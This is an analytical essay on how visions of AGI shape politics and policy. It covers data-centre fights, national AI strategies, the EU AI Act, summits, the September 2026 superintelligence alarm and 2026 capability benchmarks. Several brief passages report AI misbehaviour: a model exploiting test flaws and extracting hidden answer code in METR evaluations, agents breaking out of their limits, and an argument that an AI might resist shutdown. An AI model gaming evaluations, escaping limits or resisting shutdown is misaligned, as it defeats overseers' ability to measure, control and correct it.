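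The grid operator, ERCOT, sent data centre companies a survey with more than 250 questions, and by early December it had replies for 95 percent of the projects. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that the developers of only six projects had indicated they were willing. ERCOT thought some developers were worried about revealing exact locations and offered to publish only the county. It still planned to release combined figures, but a resident who wants to know how much water the data centre down the road will use may have to rely on the company to disclose it voluntarily.

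Companies in both states kept their figures private. Louisiana's commissioners declined to demand them, while Texas demanded them but let the companies decide whether to make them public. Abbott's order also shows that talk of national greatness need not rule out a choice, since he praised Texas's "national leadership in technological innovation and investment" in the same letter that stopped new connections.

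### Why some harms stay hidden

The Texas pause came in a year when company leaders talked about superintelligence more urgently than ever. Six weeks after Abbott's order, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Meanwhile, Texans of both parties were fighting data centres in their own communities. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised a moratorium and defeated him on 3 November, though voters had many other reasons to choose between them. Data centres were not a minor issue in 2026, so the strong form of the claim, that talk of AGI reliably pushes present harms out of view, is wrong about them.

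A critic could answer that attention came late. News coverage up to October 2024 rarely mentioned environmental damage from AI, and by then companies had already chosen many of their data centre sites. But attention to data centres seems to have grown as they were built and the electricity bills arrived, as it does with most local problems, even while people were still talking about superintelligence.

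People can also know that a data centre exists without knowing enough to judge it. In Louisiana everyone could see Hyperion, but almost nobody outside Meta could see how it had forecast its demand for power. Secrecy explains this better than distraction does, and it suggests a different remedy. Enforcing the judge's order would have given the commissioners Meta's data, but persuading people to talk less about extinction would not have.

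The public heard the same predictions about AGI whichever harm was at issue, so those predictions can't explain why data centres became an election issue and the wages of Kenyan data workers did not. Comparing the three harms suggests that the political influence of the people affected also matters. People who live near data centres own land, pay electricity bills and vote for the officials who make the decisions. Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*, reported that landowners had joined environmentalists in opposing the Louisiana plants, and that Commissioner Lewis was hearing from few people who wanted him to vote for the plants. The unemployed people whom Michigan accused could vote too, but they were scattered across the state and did not at first know about one another. A worker in Nairobi who labels text for an American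 company cannot vote in any election that decides how the United States regulates that company.

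## How have these accounts of the future shaped government policy?

Governments have adopted much of the language of an unstoppable AI future, but they have mostly used it to promote growth and justify competing with other countries. Warnings of catastrophe shaped an international summit in 2023, two American state laws and the politics of September 2026. These warnings do not seem to have stopped legislatures from passing laws against present harms. In one major retreat on those harms, the European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI after its leaders had complained about red tape.

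### Four national strategies

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, examined 14 official documents on AI that China, the United States, France and Germany issued between 2017 and 2021. Such strategy papers announce budgets and rules, but they also describe the society a government wants, so they are good evidence of which visions of AI states have taken up. The researchers read the documents closely, grouped recurring themes, and worked out how these fitted together into a story. They then compared what each government hoped AI would bring about.

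The governments of all four countries told much the same story. They said that AI was coming and would change everything, and that a country had to take part or it would fall behind and lose wealth and security. Because nobody knew how things would turn out, they argued, national leaders had to steer. Germany's high-tech strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense wrote that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances, reduce access to markets and lower the standard of living.

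Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this story contradicts itself, because it begins with a force that nobody can influence and ends with leaders steering it. They think the contradiction is useful to politicians, who can present the technology as unavoidable and still ask for support to manage it.

The governments attached AI to very different ideas of a good society, as the United States and South Korea had done with nuclear power. German officials concentrated on manufacturing and linked AI to freedom of action and self-determination. The French government wanted AI to detect diseases early, help areas short of doctors and make city transport cleaner. The first Trump administration promised to empower American workers and remove barriers to business. China's government wanted systems that could forecast threats to public order, track changes in how groups of people think, and keep society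 stable.

Some of the evidence that governments present AI as inevitable is weaker than the rest. Bareis and Katzenbach quote President Macron's remark that the AI revolution "is happening today", but he went on to say "we have to choose", which sounds more like urgency than fatalism. Their choice of documents also made that finding likely. Governments write AI strategies to justify spending money on AI, and a government that thought it could ignore the technology would have no reason to publish one.

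Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that these visions make it hard for countries to change course, because a government that has paid for a promised future needs the promise to come true. But they note that governments revise and sometimes drop their strategies, and that American policy changed substantially after the 2016 election. The wish to lead survived the next change of president. In 2021, the Biden administration wrote that the country's prosperity "hinges on foundational investments in our technological leadership". All 14 documents predate ChatGPT, and the passages Bareis and Katzenbach quote are about AI in general, so they show how states talked about the technology before AGI became a common political subject.

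### Rival visions of the EU's AI Act

Bakiner (2023), whose study Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, examined the kind of public arguments that a finished strategy leaves out. He analysed 302 papers that interested parties had submitted on the draft of the European Union's AI Act. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and places strict duties on uses it classes as high-risk.

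Bakiner found competing imaginaries in the responses. Respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, politics and law. They also disagreed about whether law can or should guide technology and how far legislators should intervene in scientific and technical disputes. Different kinds of organisation described the problems differently, and many disagreed with the lawmakers about what sort of legal oversight would suit AI.

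His result is compatible with the uniform story in the national strategies, since governments can hear many views and still adopt the same one, but it counts against the idea that a single vision of AI had taken over European politics. However, respondents to consultations choose to take part, and large companies can more easily spare the staff. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey reflect on contributing to AI policy in Britain and Canada. They found real openings for outside experts, but also that inevitability and hype came to dominate the public side of the process.

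In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared the AI Act with two other EU texts: ethical guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019 and a 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They coded each text for the future it presents as desirable, the risks it identifies and the people it makes responsible, among other things. They argue that companies have gone from being regulated to helping produce the regulation, especially where the rules deal with "systemic" risks from powerful models. They also note that technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry.

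The Act bans some uses of AI altogether, so it is odd to call it technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. Oleart and Flores Moleón have a stronger case about the code of practice, which is voluntary. But the code is a guide to complying with the Act, which companies must obey whether or not they sign. Companies gained valuable influence over how they carry out their duties, but not the power to abolish those duties.

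### Who was invited to Bletchley Park?

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, 28 governments signed the resulting declaration.

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and experts told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter that it was a missed opportunity. They called it a closed-door event too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They gave examples of harms already happening, such as an algorithm firing someone or a lender judging an applicant by postcode. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute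 and trade union federations that represent tens of millions of workers.

The guest list partly supports them. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had said that the small venue had room for about 100 people and that he expected a rough mix of ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies on the published list. Of these, 34 were technology companies, and half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States.

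The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of attendees includes specialists in present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, alongside the Centre for AI Safety. AI Now had also signed the protest letter, which the Trades Union Congress (TUC) helped to organise. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions and wider civil society had been denied proper representation. A research institute can describe what happens when software dismisses a worker, but unlike a union, it has no members who can vote out its leaders if it represents them badly.

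Summaries of the first day's discussions in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) suggest that the conversation was broader than those who signed the letter expected. As critics complained, most of the roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, sudden advances and loss of control. But participants in the roundtable on society concluded that existing systems were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", using the language of extinction to describe present harms. Those who discussed loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and thought a pause in some kinds of development might be suitable. Another group recorded a continuing debate about whether it was inevitable that AI systems would be made ever more capable.

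That last point matters for the shared-framing claim because it shows that people at an event dominated by governments and companies did question inevitability. However, the chairs approved these summaries, which don't show who raised a point or how long anyone spent on it. The critics were right about who had the most seats, but it is much harder to say whether a different guest list would have produced different policy, since the summit could not pass laws.

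### From safety to growth and rivalry

The emphasis on safety did not last. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India called the one it held a year later the AI Impact Summit. All EU member states endorsed the Paris summit's pledge, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it. ORF (2025), an Indian think tank, reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris summit that the EU had to cut red tape, and that she announced a €200 billion package to speed up AI development and use.

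In the United States, the promise of AGI had already reached officials of both parties. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, examined an interview by the journalist Ezra Klein with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI. Klein and Buchanan used half a dozen meanings of AGI, from a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, but better, to one that exceeds human abilities "in some cases". Salvaggio warned that the public bears the consequences when policymakers believe the hype.

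As evidence that the promise was hype, Salvaggio cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The question asked only about scaling, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon by another route. The survey also predates most of the progress of the past two years. Salvaggio's point about Buchanan does not depend on the survey, because officials who cannot say what they are preparing for will have trouble judging a company's claim to be close to it.

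Under President Trump, leading the world in AI became the main goal. Richter (2026) recounts in *Negotiating the future of AI* that his administration and the largest American technology companies came together in September 2025 under an agenda to "power American AI dominance". She interviewed 40 experts from several sectors in the United States, Germany and China, and found that all three countries saw themselves as in an AI race, though in different ways. Oleart and Flores Moleón found that the European Commission also referred explicitly to an "AI race" in its 2025 action plan and warned that Europe might fall behind China and the United States.

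Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that stories like these are central drivers of AI law. One of her examples is the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which Americans remember as the start of their own journey into space. A government that sees a rival's AI system as another Sputnik has a ready-made reason to spend quickly and to treat caution as defeat.

A minister who accepts the story of an AI race can believe that people could stop building AI, and still refuse to stop while China continues. The story also doesn't depend on warnings of extinction. Richter cautions against treating any of these visions as unanimous. She found that no group entirely dominated the debate in the countries she studied, although the largest companies tried to influence every part of it.

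### September 2026

The extinction warning became a central political issue again on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Within days, Amodei and other company heads were calling for AI development to slow down.

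Politicians who shared the alarm disagreed about how to respond. According to Texas Public Radio, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Steve Bannon wanted a national regulator and a complete break with China over AI. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain dominant in AI.

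On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The briefing was a clear example of what critics had complained about since the Bletchley summit, that the people who sell AI also explain its dangers to governments.

Six days later Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". An Associated Press headline described it as an accord to "self-police".

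Superintelligence had been a subject for philosophers and AI companies before it appeared in the title of a White House document. In the terms of science and technology studies, a vanguard vision had begun to acquire official institutions. On 25 September American officials had also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its own statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

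A government can easily adopt a word. Park Chung Hee's vision of atomic development came with a constitutional article and imported reactors, both much stronger institutions than a voluntary accord. In November Amodei was still asking for a law that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, so he evidently did not think the accord was enough.

### How critics answered

The science writer Philip Ball thought the panic was odd, because philosophers and scientists had been issuing the same warnings for years. In Prospect, he asked why posts by a junior researcher had made such an impression, and blamed an assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's Newsnight replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

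Ball argues that the industry's leaders prepared the public to react like this by presenting themselves as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and technical progress as something close to a law of nature. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists marvel at insiders and treat everyone else as sceptics. He also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and warns that people who build regulation around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where power lies and give up the hard work of governing the technology they already have.

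Journalists should have asked where the 10 percent came from. Hubinger's job at Anthropic gives him knowledge of its models, but there are no past cases of superintelligence on which to base the figure. However, Ball's explanation of the panic omits several incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in the two months before Coxon resigned, in which their AI agents broke out of their limits. People who took him seriously had these incidents to go on as well as his job title.

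Ball also writes that the real answer to the alarm concerns "the framing", not the probabilities. A better framing would help in deciding whom to consult, but it would not make a dangerous system safer. His list of real risks includes disruption of essential internet services and help with making biological weapons, though he thinks the latter would be hard in practice. Recent laws on catastrophic risk address similar dangers, so Ball and the people he criticises disagree less about legislation than television discussions suggest.

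### What governments put into law

If fear of a future catastrophe were crowding out ordinary regulation, as Stilgoe warns, we would expect legislators to have written rules about catastrophe and neglected everything else. This can be checked against the ten prominent policy changes in the table, which date from 2025 and 2026 and are mostly American and European.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the dates of the European changes, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the date New York's law takes effect.

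| Rule | What it does | Change | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US repeal of President Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Ends an order that dealt with discrimination and fraud, and also with safety tests of the most powerful models | Repeal | Both |
| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI | New | Present harms |
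| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Guides companies on copyright and transparency, and on severe risks from the most powerful models | New, voluntary | Both |
| Illinois law on AI therapy, August 2025 | Stops companies from offering therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional | New | Present harms |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Makes large developers publish plans for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents | New | Catastrophic risk |
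| California SB 243, October 2025 | Makes operators of companion chatbots prepare for users who express suicidal thoughts | New | Present harms |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Places similar duties on large developers from January 2027 | New | Catastrophic risk |
| EU high-risk duties, July 2026 | Postpones rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing until December 2027, and for AI in regulated products until August 2028 | Delay | Present harms |
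| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, July 2026 | Forbids these uses from December 2026 | New | Present harms |
| Texas pause on connecting data centres, August 2026 | Held up new connections to the main grid for an audit | New, temporary | Present harms |

Legislators kept regulating present harms after extinction became a political subject. Five of the new rules mainly address such harms, and two mainly address catastrophe. California passed one law of each kind within about two weeks. This record is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the crowding-out claim.

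The numbers mean little, because a different selection would give different ones and some rules matter far more than others. The EU's duties for high-risk AI cover many of the decisions critics care about most, including who gets a job or a loan, and delaying them may do more harm than several narrow bans can undo. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

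A list of laws also doesn't show what caused them. If nobody had mentioned extinction, legislators might have passed twice as many rules on bias, or they might have passed fewer, because alarm about one kind of AI may have made them willing to regulate others. Testing this would require evidence about individual decisions, such as earlier drafts of a bill, the witnesses a committee heard and the amendments it dropped for lack of time. Comparing similar legislatures that heard very different amounts about extinction would also help.

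The limited evidence on the European delay suggests that the promise of AI mattered more than the threat. Von der Leyen called for less red tape in February 2025, at a summit where growth had displaced safety, and the Commission was soon warning of a race with China and the United States. A critic could fairly answer that the promise is half of the imaginary, although it influences policy through a different mechanism from distraction. If officials believe that AI will decide which countries prosper, protecting job applicants from a biased program can look like something that would hold Europe back.

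The present harms that legislators did address, such as faked intimate images, also have easily identified victims and perpetrators whom few businesses will publicly defend. Rules on hiring and credit impose costs on employers and banks across the economy, which have lawyers to contest such rules. This difference may explain the pattern in the European entries better than anything people were saying about superintelligence.

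The two categories also overlap. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if, in a single incident, an AI system could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A cyberattack on a chemical plant could do that without AGI, so a legislator could vote for the law and still think that talk of human extinction was nonsense.

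### Does alarm serve the companies?

The accord of September 2026 is good evidence for critics who say that these accounts of the future shape policy. After weeks of warnings that AI might kill everyone, six companies promised to supervise themselves and hire outside auditors. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. Altman and Amodei also gained a hearing at the Security Council that neither could have expected as the head of an ordinary software firm.

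But the accord's weakness seems to have been due more to the president than to the alarm. Trump had rejected binding guardrails, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Some signatories had asked for stronger regulation. OpenAI called for compulsory national rules on 9 September, less than three weeks before the ceremony, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Amodei wanted regulation of every American company developing frontier AI.

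A company risks little by asking for regulation that the government is unlikely to impose, so its political spending is a better guide to what it wants. By this measure, the industry is divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, the fund that campaigns against supporters of regulation, with Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. Africanews reports that Anthropic is leading a fundraising effort to match this kind of spending. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, has argued against a slowdown. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have long talked about safety while working to keep regulation to a minimum.

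If warnings of extinction reliably led to lenient rules, these companies would have little reason to spend so much fighting the people who take the warnings seriously. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret, because the company asked for mandatory rules while its president helped to fund campaigns against politicians who wanted to write some. These actions are consistent if OpenAI hopes that one mild national law will replace stricter laws in states such as California and New York, but its request alone is not enough to show that this was its aim.

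Alarm probably gives some company leaders authority. The evidence that it also leads to weak regulation is poor, because the administration that regulated them lightly also mocked effective altruists and talked about dominance. Anthropic has the clearest interest in alarm, because its reputation for caution becomes more valuable as people become more frightened.

According to Africanews, Andreessen and his accelerationist allies call those who warn of extinction a front for companies that want to use regulation to crush their rivals. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, is among the loudest to object on behalf of small firms. Critics such as Bender and Stilgoe share this suspicion of the warnings, but they want governments to restrain the industry more.

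People use the accusation to argue both for and against regulation, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular law is good. The text of the law is more useful. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they apply to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to a start-up with ten employees.

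## Does the critique hold up as AI systems become more capable?

Some critics say that AGI is an illusion, or that present methods come nowhere near it. Others say only that the vision of AGI gives a few companies too much power, regardless of what machines can eventually do. Test results from 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that AI systems were not really becoming more capable, although they don't show that AGI has arrived. They don't weaken the objection about power. The year's events also blurred the line between present harms and existential risk, which people on both sides had relied on.

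### The claim that AGI is an illusion

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. He gave an earlier version of the argument in the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024). He argued that people wrongly credit machines with human goals, desires and an urge to preserve themselves, and wrongly assume that superior powers of calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. He thinks the resulting fear diverts attention from specific, immediate risks and encourages overregulation. Tess Malone's summary of the 2025 article recommends separate rules for separate fields, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling copyright.

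Mueller's arguments work better against an all-powerful machine than against AGI, because a system could match people at most cognitive tasks and still be unable to take over the world. The charge that people attribute human desires to machines also does not address the best-known argument that AI is dangerous. As summarised in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a machine might resist being switched off even if it had no wish to live.

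Salvaggio's claim is easier to test. In October 2025 he called the evidence of progress towards AGI "flimsy" and wrote that people often mistake better-presented language for better reasoning. Results from more capable systems could also undermine the theory of deep hype, because it treats AGI as a promise too distant for anyone to check.

Critics concerned with power do not need to predict what machines will be able to do. The AI Now Institute objects that companies have made AGI's supposedly transformative effects central to their pitch to investors. In a poll that Salvaggio cites, 77 percent of the AI researchers preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Someone could share that preference because they thought AGI was possible.

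### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of Salvaggio's claim because fluent writing does not improve a model's score. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says that people can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026, leading AI models could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

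OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, did far better, but its score depended on how much earlier information it could retain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, programs that connect a model to a test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

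| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning had a large and slightly erratic effect on Astra's score with the Standard harness, but almost none with the Provider Adapter. The games seem to have been fairly easy for Astra when it had access to its earlier reasoning. Human players also remember what they have just tried, so the Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer for comparisons with people, though the Standard score is better for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the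 Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness.

Even the lower figure is much higher than the scores from earlier in the year. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they won, and acknowledged that it was wrong. Better presentation can't explain these results, but they come from closed games with fixed rules and goals, which ARC Prize says do not represent the complexity of the real world.

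### Is Astra AGI?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that people might later decide AGI had been created around this time, and that "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats his remark as a claim by the company. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

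ARC Prize praised the Astra model warmly but declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of games covers very few human skills. It had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

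OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of workplace tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, according to Live Science. Astra did worse than Sol on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

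In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent of the tasks and Astra 9.6 percent. No model completed any of the legal tasks. Safety filters blocked some of the work, and Astra came first when SemiAnalysis left out the three affected fields. Start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, so they had a commercial reason to show how much the models still had to learn. The 12 percent score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks a human professional would finish in the eight hours allowed.

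The prices in GDPx suggest one reason firms might adopt such agents slowly. Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per task, or roughly $430 per completed task. That could be cheap for a day of professional work, but only about one result in eight was good. To find it, the firm would need someone qualified to check a valuation or a contract, and such people are expensive.

GPT-6 Astra does not meet OpenAI's definition on this evidence, but the evidence goes out of date quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported on the model that followed it in November. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and by 6.2 points on OpenAI's successor to GDPval. Both gains are measured against an earlier model, so neither shows that GPT-6.2 Astra outperforms people.

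A separate dispute is about whether behaviour alone can show that a system has general intelligence. Early in 2026 a commentary in Nature declared that AGI had already arrived, because large language models meet the standard we apply to people, who are not perfect either. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objected that this argument depends on functionalism, a theory that judges minds by what they do. Test scores can't settle his objection, because they only record behaviour. But an illustrator who loses work to an AI system, or a company whose network one breaks into, has the same problem whether or not the system thinks.

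### Longer tasks and messier work

METR, the evaluator that Amodei mentioned in his call for a slowdown, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. An agent with a "time horizon" of four hours therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert four hours, but it can't necessarily do half a day of somebody's job.

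In recent years this length had been doubling roughly every four months. As the models improved, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. METR (2026) also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which it cheated.

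*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse when success was hard to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

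The difference probably comes from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It works less well for decisions like choosing next year's research project, because nobody can tell for months whether the choice was right.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks have misled forecasters for this reason. In data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI in their own work, he found that models could manage only much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggested. The length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Four months is short, though, and employees who come to trust a model may give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement.

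### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, makes it harder for sceptics to claim that nobody has seen AI accelerate AI research in a lasting way. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires such acceleration, since each machine has to help design a better one.

METR's investigators had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, including training data records, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main finding, that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use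 of AI, though with great uncertainty.

According to the report, it is unclear what the doubling means, because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR saw no sign of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

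In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who warns of extinction, interprets the findings as grim. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, less than a year away. A doubling over one year at one company is some evidence for this, but an explosion would require the rate of progress to keep rising. Naam's data are evidence against one, but they come mostly from other companies because Anthropic had not released enough data for him to make much use of it.

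The redactions support the critics who worry about power. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had been most useful in reaching the conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but a private company is still deciding how much anyone else may learn about a development that could affect everyone. Meta similarly kept its electricity forecast from the Louisiana commission that had to plan around it.

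METR had also looked at Anthropic's research in September, with far less access. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. Such testing is better than none, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission cannot fully make up for that company's secrecy.

### Who changed their minds?

Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These people took rapid progress seriously and still underestimated it. ARC Prize was also wrong about how efficiently a successful AI would play.

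Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, changed his view less. On launch day, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that Astra looked like "a genuine advance". He had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated when Astra wrote down the rules of a game in a compact notation of its own. But he said nobody knew how robust this ability was, and he expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. METR's update and GDPx have so far mostly supported his caution.

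The psychologist Steven Pinker has conceded less. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The blogger Scott Alexander answered him in an open letter full of Pinker's earlier predictions. In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome simple failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but newer models soon did.

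Alexander also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on different tests. He adds that nobody needs a perfect definition of size to see that a cruise ship is bigger than a person. This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to machines. It is compatible with Astra's uneven results, because models can improve at nearly everything over several generations even if one new model gets worse at something.

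Pinker's failed predictions do not refute his point about knowledge. A brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, which is one of the limits Amodei accepts in his essay on the benefits of AI. The need for experiments could slow an AI system considerably, but the system could still overtake people. Mueller's point about physical control is limited in a similar way, because people now run banks, power grids and laboratories through computers, and a machine without a body could do a lot of damage to these systems.

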